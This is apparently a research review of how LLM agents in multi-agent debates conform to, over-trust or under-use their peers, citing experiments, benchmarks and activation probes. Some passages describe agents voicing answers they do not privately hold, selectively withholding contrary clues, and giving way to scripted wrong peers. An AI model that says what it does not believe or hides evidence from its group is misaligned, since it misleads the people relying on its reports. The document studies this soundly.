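Ko and colleagues found that more capable peers lowered a deciding agent's score more when they argued for a wrong answer. With three wrong peers, an agent running Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro if the peers ran the same model, and 22.6% if they ran the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The agent wasn't told which model wrote each argument, so the difference must have come from the arguments. Capability wasn't the only factor, because the agent scored 25.2% when the wrong peers ran GPT-4o, a stronger model than Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are persuaded more by arguments from their own family.

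A single stronger peer usually had a small effect. Replacing one wrong 7B peer with a 14B one lowered the 7B agent's accuracy from 38.8% to 37.6% on MMLU-Pro and from 73.8% to 67.6% on questions about which software tool to use. Ko and colleagues describe one case in which the 7B agent sided with a lone 14B peer against four peers who all had the right answer. They picked this case as an illustration, but it shows that an agent can side with a wrong dissenter as well as ignore a right one.

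A single peer could also gain influence by writing more. When Ko and colleagues lengthened one wrong peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on BBQ. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions where the text contained the answer, and almost none where it didn't.

The style of the peers' arguments affected only the larger of these two models. Ko and colleagues had three wrong peers stress their credentials, present formal-looking evidence or appeal to emotion. Credentials and evidence lowered the 14B agent's accuracy across MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it by up to 7 points on the ambiguous BBQ questions. The 7B agent, which was already doing badly against three wrong peers, got no worse. A more capable model may notice more about an argument, including things unrelated to whether it's correct.

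The evidence on whether confidence makes wrong peers more persuasive is mixed. Hussain and Nielbo found that four wrong peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain than when they simply stated the answer. On SimpleQA the share of reversed answers fell from 71.0% to 58.3%, and plain statements were also more persuasive on the other two datasets. A one-line reason made the peers slightly more persuasive on MMLU (24.9% against 22.8%). By contrast, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another argued confidently and emotionally for a false one. The model judging between them often chose the false answer. That experiment changed confidence and emotional wording together, so confidence alone may not explain the result.

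Job titles had a modest effect. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in the mixed group a title such as team leader or research director, harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 20.6% and beneficial revision fell from 32.7% to 30.4%. In unanimous groups, a title added only 2 to 3 points. The researchers also raised the number of titled peers from one to five out of six, with the remaining peers giving the opposite answer. Models then moved towards the titled side about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. Each extra titled peer also added a vote for that side, so we can't say how much of the increase came from the titles. But models seem to have been poor at telling when the titled side was right, since the two increases were nearly equal.

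### Peers who have been right or wrong before

Weng and colleagues' benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 reasoning questions and also tests how a model responds to peers whose earlier answers it has seen. In a "trust" sequence, six peers give right answers for several rounds and then all give the same wrong answer to the last question. In a "doubt" sequence, they are wrong for several rounds and right at the end. The model has to judge for itself which earlier answers were correct.

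Weng and colleagues report averages for the largest model in each of five families. Of the answers they got right alone, these models lost 23.5% to wrong peers with no history and 31.3% to wrong peers with a good history. They lost 47.2% in the doubt sequence, even though the peers were giving the right answer. Llama3.1-8B lost 91.2% of its right answers in that sequence, and GPT-4o lost 26.6%.

Weng and colleagues count the doubt losses as conformity, but a model that gives up a right answer after its peers endorse it is moving away from them. They suggest the models had learned to distrust the group. Several rounds of wrong answers in the context may instead have made the models reason worse, and none of the benchmark's set-ups distinguishes between these explanations.

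The trust losses don't clearly show poor judgement either. A peer that has been right five times in a row deserves more weight on the sixth question, so if the experimenter then makes that peer wrong, good evidence will mislead the agent. For Llama3-70B, lengthening the history of correct answers from one round to five raised the losses from 33.9% to 44.4%, which is roughly what we'd expect from an agent that takes the record into account.

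In another version, one of the six peers broke with the majority and gave the right answer on the last question. This raised Qwen2-72B's losses from about 30% to 39.9%. But that peer had been wrong in all the earlier rounds, which may be why its dissent didn't help. We can't tell from Weng and colleagues' result how the model would have treated a correct dissenter with a good record.

### Debates that lower accuracy

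In the experiments so far, researchers decided when the peers would be wrong. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield instead let models debate using their own answers. Groups of three agents debated for two rounds and then voted, on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), MMLU and grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). The results are based on 100 sampled questions per task and five runs. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%.

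| Group | CommonsenseQA, vote before → after debate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
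| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Across ten groups and three tasks, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes are small enough to be chance, but several of the losses in groups with a Mistral agent are too large for that. Wynn and colleagues also found that more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other agents shared it, which is the position of a lone correct dissenter.

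I find this stronger evidence of over-trust than the switches in scripted experiments. An agent that knows how reliable its peers are can't lose accuracy on average by reading their answers, because it could always ignore them. If real answers from real peers make agents less accurate over many questions, the agents are giving those answers the wrong weight. The mistake is understandable, since nobody told them that one peer was much weaker than the others. This design also can't rule out that some answers would have got worse if the agents had answered again without seeing any peers.

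Debate doesn't always make answers worse. In a study by Hao and colleagues, the majority vote of five copies of GPT-4o rose from 76.2% to 77.4% after the copies read each other's reasoning. But the vote reached the same score when each copy reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than reconsidering alone did.

### Prompts that make models hold firm

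Qu and colleagues tested two ways of getting a model to think harder, and both reduced beneficial revision as well as harmful revision. In one, the model reasoned step by step before both of its answers. In the other, it reflected on the conversation after its second answer and could change it again. When peers were unanimously wrong, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5%, and reflection cut it to 41.2%. But when peers were unanimously right, beneficial revision fell from 52.7% to 32.5% with reasoning and to 33.4% with reflection.

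Reflection mostly returned models to their first answer. It undid 41.1% of the harmful revisions caused by unanimous wrong peers and 27.7% of the beneficial revisions caused by unanimous right peers, so it was only somewhat selective. Step-by-step reasoning kept a model's earlier argument in its context, and a wrong argument gave the model a reason to resist correction.

BenchForm's mitigations show the same difficulty. Weng and colleagues tried system prompts that cast the model as an independent thinker, and a prompt that asked it to double-check its answer. They measured the independence rate, which is the share of initially right answers that survive both the trust and the doubt sequences. With the independent persona, Llama3-70B's rate rose from 28.6% to 40.0%, and Qwen2-72B's rose from 57.6% to 68.6%. Double-checking raised Llama3-70B's rate further, to 68.5%. But with double-checking,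 the share of initially right answers that Qwen2-72B gave up in the trust sequence rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, and the model became less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. The independence rate doesn't measure that last effect, because it counts only answers that were right to begin with.

Wynn and colleagues told each agent to maximise its payoff, which it would receive only for a correct answer. This didn't reduce how often the agents gave up right answers, and in many cases they did so more often, probably because telling a model to value accuracy doesn't help it work out which answer is accurate.

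Hussain and Nielbo tested six interventions for both kinds of error. Five asked for an immediate answer, and each of these made models more resistant to wrong peers only by making them less open to right ones. On MMLU, reflection reduced the loss of right answers by 7.9 points but also reduced corrections of wrong answers by 15.3 points. On each dataset, a straight line fitted the results for these five methods and the unassisted models well, although six data points aren't many. Even a prompt that Hussain and Nielbo wrote to favour neither the majority nor the model's first answer fell on the line. Their explanation is that a model with only its own answer and the group's can change how much weight it gives each, but has no new evidence about which is right.

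The sixth intervention let the model work through the question before it answered. On MMLU subjects where models could reliably derive the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and openness to correction by 9.6. On the harder science questions and on SimpleQA, it raised one while lowering the other, as the other interventions did. Reasoning helps when it gives the agent independent evidence. A model can't derive someone's date of birth, so it would need to look it up to do better on that kind of question.

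### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. More capable models seem to lose fewer right answers, though the reason isn't fully clear. Among the models Hussain and Nielbo tested, those with higher accuracy conformed less, while size made no difference. The pattern was much stronger across MMLU subjects, where the models' accuracy on a subject correlated at −0.92 with how often wrong peers changed their right answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* does find less conformity in larger models, most clearly when they reason before answering. In that paper, models that could solve more than 70% of the questions unaided gave in to a unanimous wrong majority about 10% of the time, or about 5% with reasoning. The paper's human benchmark, taken from Asch, is 32%.

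An agent that rarely gives up right answers on easy questions may do so more often on hard ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that the same model conforms more as a task gets harder. Agents are also more likely to need their peers' help on hard tasks.

There is little direct evidence on the strongest recent models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested conformed, but mainly when the peers' answer was close to the model's own. When the answers were far apart, conformity was negligible. Ten peers often swayed a model no more than five did, and sometimes less. The paper suggests that a group could still lead a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. Conforming mainly to nearby answers fits the updating rule fairly well, since a model needs less evidence to adopt an answer it already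 considers plausible. It also means a test with an obviously wrong answer could make a model look safer than it is.

In their checks, Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus both sometimes adopted peers' answers after holding firm when alone. With no peers, DeepSeek changed 11.9% of its answers on the disputed MMLU-Pro questions and Qwen changed 74.1%. A newer model's high switching rate may therefore be a poor measure of how it responds to peers.

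### When an agent ought to switch

The main objection to calling these results over-trust is that an agent usually should switch when several competent, independent peers disagree with it. The case for switching is even stronger on multiple-choice questions than on the yes/no questions used earlier to explain the updating rule. Peers who make independent mistakes will often choose different wrong options, so agreement among them is better evidence that their answer is right.

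Suppose a question has $k$ options, the agent has confidence $p$ in answer A, and it spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the others. Each peer is right with probability $r$ and picks evenly among the wrong options when it isn't. If $n$ independent peers all say B, the odds of A against B become

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{p(k-1)}{1-p}\times\left(\frac{1-r}{(k-1)\,r}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in its answer to a four-option question, and its peers, each 60% accurate, all choose the same other option. The odds favoring the agent's answer over theirs start at 27 to 1. They fall to 6 to 1 after one peer answers, 1.33 to 1 after two and 0.30 to 1 after three, so the agent should switch after three. On a yes/no question, the same agent would keep its answer until a sixth peer disagreed. If six such peers chose the same other option on a four-option question, even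 an agent that was 99.9% sure should switch.

In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the models had some reason to see the peers this way. The prompt said that "other people" had shared their initial answers, which suggests six humans who hadn't yet influenced each other. If those people were independent and each was right 60% of the time, then on a four-option question all six would agree on the right answer nearly 2,800 times as often as on the same wrong one. The experiment deliberately showed the models unanimous wrong answers, which would almost never occur under those assumptions. A model that switched may therefore have followed a sensible policy that led to the wrong answer in this rare case.

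This excuse holds only if the peers are independent. If the six peers were copies that always gave the same answer, they would count as one peer, and the agent with confidence 0.9 should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 0.81. The experiments described here generally leave the model to guess whether its peers are independent. Hu and Qu found that an unattributed, repeated sentence had a greater effect than named speakers did, which suggests that at least some small models weren't reasoning about sources at all.

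A test with one peer raises no question of whether the peers are independent. The earlier rule for a single dissenter, that the agent should switch only if $r$ is greater than $p$, holds for any number of options. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, models gave up 11.2% of their correct MMLU answers when one peer gave a wrong answer. Switching would be justified if the models had low confidence in those answers and had evidence that the peer was more reliable. We would need to know both $r$ and $p$ to call it over-trust.

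### What an experiment has to control

To show over-trust, an experiment needs a standard for how much the agent should have moved, and has to rule out other reasons for the change. The work so far suggests several controls:

- Ask the model again with no peers, in the same words. In one check by Hao and colleagues, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while a request to reconsider changed 16.7%.
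- Separate answers the model knew from lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up about 12% of right answers on MMLU, and up to 57% on a harder science test. When they kept only answers that had survived one wrong peer, four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on the science test. So guessing explains some of the switching, but not all of it.
- Use right and wrong peers with equal support, on questions of similar difficulty, and report both kinds of revision.
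- Tell the model how accurate its peers are and whether they worked independently, or let it observe enough to find out. Then vary both. An agent that gives six copies as much weight as six independent peers, after learning which is which, is over-trusting the copies.
- Avoid instructions that tell the model to rely on the group, as in Ko and colleagues' prompts.

The experimenter also has to measure how sure the model was beforehand. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), compares a model's probabilities after new evidence with what Bayes' theorem says they should be, given its probabilities before. With peers in place of the user, a larger shift towards the peers' answer than calculated would suggest over-trust.

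That test checks whether the model is consistent with its own stated beliefs. A model that wrongly believed its peers were 99% accurate could pass it and still often give up right answers, so the experimenter would also have to compare those beliefs with the peers' actual record. The stated probabilities also might not match what the model represents internally, so a model could seem persuaded when it had only changed its reply.

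## Agreeing in words and being persuaded

When an agent changes its answer to match its peers, they may have convinced it, or it may only be repeating what they said. Social psychologists call it private acceptance when a person would give the group's answer even if nobody could hear, and public compliance when a person gives the group's answer but still believes a different one.

The difference between complying and being persuaded matters to anyone who counts agreeing agents as evidence. Suppose three independent peers, each right 70% of the time, answer a yes/no question. One says yes and two say no, which should leave an undecided reader 30% confident in yes. If the two then switch to yes just to be agreeable, a reader who still treats the answers as independent will be 93% confident in yes, although nobody has learned anything about the question. The group may also be able to recover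 the old answer by asking an agent in private if that agent only complied, but not if it accepted the error.

### Asking agents in private

To ask a language model agent a question privately, a program usually makes a separate call. It gives the agent the conversation so far, asks for its answer and keeps the reply out of the shared thread.

Some researchers assign the private view instead. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents opinions opposed to a group norm and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. Average conformity exceeded 80% in six of eight models. This shows that models will play a person who keeps quiet, but because the prompt supplied the private view, the result can't show that a model holds one answer of its own while stating another. Off-the-record confessions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*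 (2026), an agent in a story about a climate endorsement explains that it backed the chair "to protect our standing", but a story like this makes that kind of line likely.

On factual questions, agents can instead be persuaded without agreeing in words. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed one question for 16 rounds, with three of them instructed to keep asserting the same false answer. The other seven gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns, but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. When their private answer was false, in the chat they usually ignored the claim or hedged. Someone reading only the transcript would have thought the agents believed the false answer much less often than they did.

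An open chat doesn't force anyone to state an answer, which may explain part of this gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because agents whose private answer was true rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, while agents whose private answer was false endorsed it in only 34.3% of theirs. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the agents were just summarising the discussion. When asked specifically for their own view, the agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. But a private call hides an agent's reply from its peers while leaving their words in its context, and Hu and Qu found that a repeated line with no speaker is enough to change many answers.

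The same problem affects attempts to undo the influence. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four agents decide whether to approve a case, stop it or send it for review. Qwen2.5-7B was right 77.0% of the time alone, but only 29.2% of the time when scripted comments hinted that the group favoured a wrong option. When the agents also saw what the other three had decided alone, accuracy returned to 77.1%. The agents may have misjudged what the group thought and given their own answer once corrected, or they may have followed whatever group opinion they saw, which would also restore accuracy because most of those earlier decisions were right. The second explanation fits quite well with Qwen2.5-7B's results, since it fell furthest of the nine models and then recovered 99.6% of its lost answers.

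Expressions of agreement can also change while the answers stay the same. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on opinion questions among GPT-5.6 models, and between one of them and models from other developers. Agents reported strong agreement with a peer's message in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, and in 10% to 19% when told to stress-test each position. Yet an agent's first and last choices were the same in over 90% of comparisons. In one debate, two agents completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. One still challenged two of the other's reasons, and the other accepted both corrections and kept its choice. A program that judged consensus from the tone of such replies would mostly measure the effect of the instructions.

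### Looking for a fact that nobody states

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on questions that take two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, a model must get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid. Nobody in the conversation writes "Spain", so any trace of it in the activations when the model answers has to come from the model's own processing.

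The experiment ran as follows:

1. The agent answered alone. Ni and Zou used only facts for which the model knew both steps, and continued only if its answer was right.
2. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without mentioning Italy.
3. A moderator asked the agent to answer again, with its earlier answer still in its context. Ni and Zou recorded the activations at the point where the new answer would begin.

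A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The Jacobian lens converts a middle layer's numbers into a ranking of the word pieces the model is poised to produce. Ni and Zou measured how often the original middle fact (Spain) ranked in the top 100 out of at least 128,000 word pieces, then subtracted the rate for a control, a middle fact from an unrelated question, to get a score. A score of 0 means the original fact appeared no more often than the control, and the maximum is 1. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before running its test questions.

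The researchers had first tried to read the agent's answer as a multiple-choice letter. To test that method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect even a mismatch they had created.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score for the original fact | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score for the original fact |
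|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

All eight scores are for agents that had just given the peers' wrong answer. With the earlier answer visible, the original middle fact was still clearly present in three models and almost absent in Llama. Qwen3.5-4B's score of 0.85 comes from only 54 agents, because that model rarely gave the peers' answer.

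### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

An agent that can see its earlier answer, "Madrid", might work back from it to Spain. To rule this out, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)" and repeated the test. Agents that gave in still represented the original middle fact in all four models, including Llama. They also represented it when they had given no earlier answer. The model can therefore work out the fact from the question while stating the majority's answer.

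This also weakens the idea that an agent is keeping its opinion to itself. A model may represent Spain just because it is reading a question about a church in Spain, whatever it then answers. In the main experiment, agents that gave in also represented the middle fact behind the peers' answer, at 0.40, 0.21 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B. On average, their activations therefore contained traces of the facts behind both answers.

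Hiding a model's earlier answer from it also had a large effect on behaviour. Qwen3.5-4B went from giving in on 8% of questions to 89%, so most of its firmness came from seeing what it had already said. Llama gave in less often, dropping from 90% to 71%. The deciding agents that Ko and colleagues tested had no earlier answer of their own, which may be part of the reason wrong majorities swayed them so much.

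A low score doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. When a coordinator required agents to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, they almost always complied, and their scores for the original fact dropped to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 for the other three models. Compliance alone can therefore make an agent look as if it has dropped the fact, so Llama's score of 0.03 doesn't show whether its agents had changed their minds.

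### Trying to bring the answer back

If an agent that has given in can still use the original fact, strengthening that fact might restore its original answer. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the pattern for the fact to the model's activations. The original answer became the most likely next output in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the pattern for an unrelated fact. Adding the original fact's pattern did not help in Gemma or Llama, although adding the pattern for the answer itself worked in every model.

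The two Qwen models therefore give the best evidence of compliance without acceptance. However, Ni and Zou chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6-27B the margins of error for the original and unrelated facts touch. Gemma may still have used the fact even though the intervention failed, since a single intervention at one point could have missed how the model uses it.

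Ni and Zou caution that they have not shown a represented premise to be a belief. The scores also depend on the cut-off. If the fact has to rank in the top 10, Qwen3.5-4B's score falls from 0.85 to 0.12 and the other models' scores fall to zero. The models are small, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and each had learned only 3% to 9% of the facts well enough to be tested on them. The peers repeated one scripted sentence, which is unlike a real debate. When three copies of each model debated freely, Llama was the only model with enough agents giving in to allow an analysis, and those 29 agents scored 0.20.

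Several parts of the project failed, including the attempt to read answer letters. Ni and Zou also planned a test with people as the middle fact, but never ran it because it didn't meet the criteria set for it. They had predicted that agents that had answered before would represent the original fact more strongly, but this held only for Gemma.

### Which changes needed a peer

Some changes towards a peer's answer have little to do with the peer. Hao and colleagues used the three conditions of their GPT-4o experiment to sort the changes by what it took to produce them. They call it reconsideration instability if an agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, and strict conformity if it kept its answer alone but switched to a peer's after seeing only the peers' answers. Other agents switched only when they also saw the peers' reasoning.

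| What the agent needed to change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The answer never changed in another 1,687 cases, and 143 cases fitted none of these patterns. Of the answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 55% also changed without peers, though not always to the same answer. Counting every change as a conversion would therefore greatly overstate the peers' influence.

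Among the agents that changed their answer only after reading an argument, slightly more lost a right answer than gained one. A follow-up used 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time when a peer merely asserted that it was correct, 78% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. The generic text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lowering adoption from 24% to 12%. So an agent that responds to an argument rather than to the number of votes can still be swayed by the wrong features of the argument.

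These categories don't separate compliance from acceptance. An agent that changes its answer after seeing only its peers' answers may be treating them as good evidence, and Hao and colleagues never asked it again in private. They describe the categories as patterns of response, not mechanisms. The sorting is also somewhat noisy, because identical calls to GPT-4o on another set of questions gave different answers in 22% of comparisons.

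### What unspoken dissent costs a group

A simple model shows how compliance and acceptance combine to keep a group wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, consider a group in which nearly everyone holds the wrong answer. An agent with the right answer hides it and states the majority's with probability $c$, and an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability $a$. If the agent speaks up, its dissent makes others reconsider, and $\gamma$ is the net rate at which this produces right answers. Each round multiplies the size of the correct minority by

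$$1-ca+(1-c)\gamma,$$

so the minority grows only if

$$c<\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, if half of the agents that hide their answer also give it up ($a=0.5$), the correct minority grows only if agents hide their answers less than 55% of the time. If only a tenth give it up, the limit rises to 86%. With pure compliance ($a=0$), the right answer can spread as long as any agent speaks up. The model assumes that reconsidering leads to the right answer more often than to a wrong one, which isn't always true in real debates.

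When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. Forcing them to state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had often differed. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in both settings, so asking them to be frank couldn't recover an answer they no longer gave in private.

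A unanimous final round doesn't show how many agents were persuaded. A private poll can reveal compliance, but the private answers may contain more errors than the ones agents voiced, and only answers recorded before the exchange are free of the peers' influence. An unspoken answer is also no more likely to be right. In their free debates, Ni and Zou also took a vote using the answer that ranked highest in each agent's activations. After the first exchange, the ordinary vote was at least as accurate as this one for every model, for example 78% against 70% for Qwen3.6-27B.

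## Under-trust: knowledge in the group that the group does not use

A group of agents can have all the information it needs to reach the right answer and still get it wrong. Sometimes an agent doesn't share something it knows. Sometimes it does, but the others can't tell that it is the one to believe. Sometimes they know which agent to believe and still don't adopt its answer.

These failures need different remedies, because sharing more facts doesn't help a group that ignores its expert, and naming the expert doesn't help if nobody has stated the deciding fact. Of these failures, only ignoring a known expert is plainly under-trust, because the agents have a report, know that its source is good and give it too little weight. An agent that never hears a fact hasn't misjudged anyone, though the group ends up just as wrong. Chu and Huang measured another kind of under-trust, needless checks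 of a peer.

### A problem no member can solve alone

Psychologists study unshared knowledge with a task called a hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that everyone in the group has point to a wrong option. Other facts reveal the right one, but each member has only some of them, and nobody knows which of their facts the others lack.

In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), four village leaders must choose where to evacuate.

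| | West City, over a bridge | East Town, through a tunnel | North Hill, by driveway or on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone knows** | Hotels are ready with supplies | There is shelter, with volunteers | The school lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails |
| **One agent each knows** | A: the river is just below the bridge. B: a dam upstream is about to release water | C: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. D: a massive fire blocks the truck | Nothing further |

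On the shared facts, North Hill looks worst. A's private fact doesn't change that, because the bridge stays open while the river is below it. B knows that water is coming but not how high the river already is. C has no reason to think the truck is in trouble, and D doesn't know where the truck is. Together, A's and B's facts imply that the bridge will flood, and C's and D's imply that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

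Sharing half the facts isn't enough here. If only A and B share what they know, the group correctly rules out West City but probably heads for the blocked tunnel.

In a hidden profile, unlike the case of a lone correct dissenter, there may be no correct member to find before the discussion. All four agents may reason well from the information they have and still choose wrongly. In that case, neither taking a vote nor asking who is most confident can help.

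### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues turned this design into a benchmark of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. They wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 answered it correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one agent's share.

They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, agents in groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, made of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, reached 67.1%, against about 98% for the same model with all the facts. Groups of GPT-5-Nano agents were no more accurate after discussion than before. Models that did well with all the facts didn't reliably do well in groups.

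People find these tasks hard too. Li and colleagues gave three of them to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. With only three tasks, this is a rough comparison, but the people seem to have been better at pooling facts and worse at using them. They were still far from good at pooling. Groups of people tend to dwell on what everyone already knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without facilitation, and 2.3 when a language model facilitated the whole group. Facilitation aimed at individual members halved the repetition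 of shared facts but raised disclosure only to 1.9, so people who spend less time on shared facts don't necessarily bring up many more private ones.

Larger groups did worse in HiddenBench. GPT-4.1 agents were right 51% of the time in groups of three, 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. Each group size above four had only five tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes, so the exact decline means little. But a group of seven also has more facts to bring together, so it has more ways to fail.

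### Where the facts get lost

The groups might have failed because agents didn't share their facts or because they couldn't combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues had each agent's opening message include everything it knew. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so these models could combine the facts once they had them.

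Adding a secretary, an agent that summarised the discussion after each round, helped GPT-4.1 much less, which reached only 24.1%. A summary can't include a fact that nobody has mentioned. Gemini-2.5-Flash rose to 71.3% with the secretary, so its agents had probably mentioned some of the facts and then not used them.

Asking agents to share information helped only partly. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when the prompt said that agents had different information, and to 46.7% when it instructed them to share everything. The test itself may be part of the problem, because its standard prompt also instructs agents to limit each reply to one or two sentences. An agent with several facts has to choose among them without knowing which ones are new to the others. More rounds didn't clearly help, since accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after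 20.

Agents also choose facts to share that suit the answer they already favour. Mansuri and colleagues ran hidden-profile discussions in which each message could carry a recommendation and at most one private clue. Models that reason before answering tended to disclose clues that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones. This is especially harmful in a hidden profile, because nearly everyone starts with the wrong answer and the group needs the contrary clues to correct it. Switching reasoning off in the same models increased the benefit of discussion, though Mansuri and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents keeping their private answers more often.

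In another test, Li and colleagues instructed some agents to argue against the others. Including one such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, perhaps by delaying agreement until more facts had come out, but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents were already pooling their facts well on these tasks, and an agent told to disagree seems to have disrupted that.

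A fixed procedure worked for all three models tested. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain, and votes. The procedure never tells agents that their information differs. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

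### Consilience: a program that decides who speaks

Under a fixed procedure, every agent gets the same question, regardless of what the group has already shared. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a program directs the conversation instead. Before each turn, every agent reports how probable it thinks each option is. The program combines these reports with measures of the transcript, such as whether the last message added a fact or repeated one, and whether the group has become confident without new evidence.

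The program then asks an agent to test the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or briefly give evidence for or against an option. Requests to explain a disagreement go to the agent whose probabilities are furthest from the group's average. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, on the assumption that it has the most left to tell. The program never answers the question itself.

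On HiddenBench, the version of Consilience that chose its requests by simple rules averaged 83% over 12 models. Ordinary discussion, in which agents took turns and nobody managed the conversation, averaged 26%. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged about 70%, and the rule-based version beat them on 11 of the 12 models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model and the strongest of the 12, scored 43.1% in ordinary discussion, 95.4% with all the facts and 100% under Consilience.

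The way the facts were presented may explain why the Consilience agents beat the fully informed ones. The Consilience agents heard the facts one at a time, with comments on what each ruled out, while the fully informed agents had to sort through all of them at once. A fairer comparison would have let the fully informed agents talk as well.

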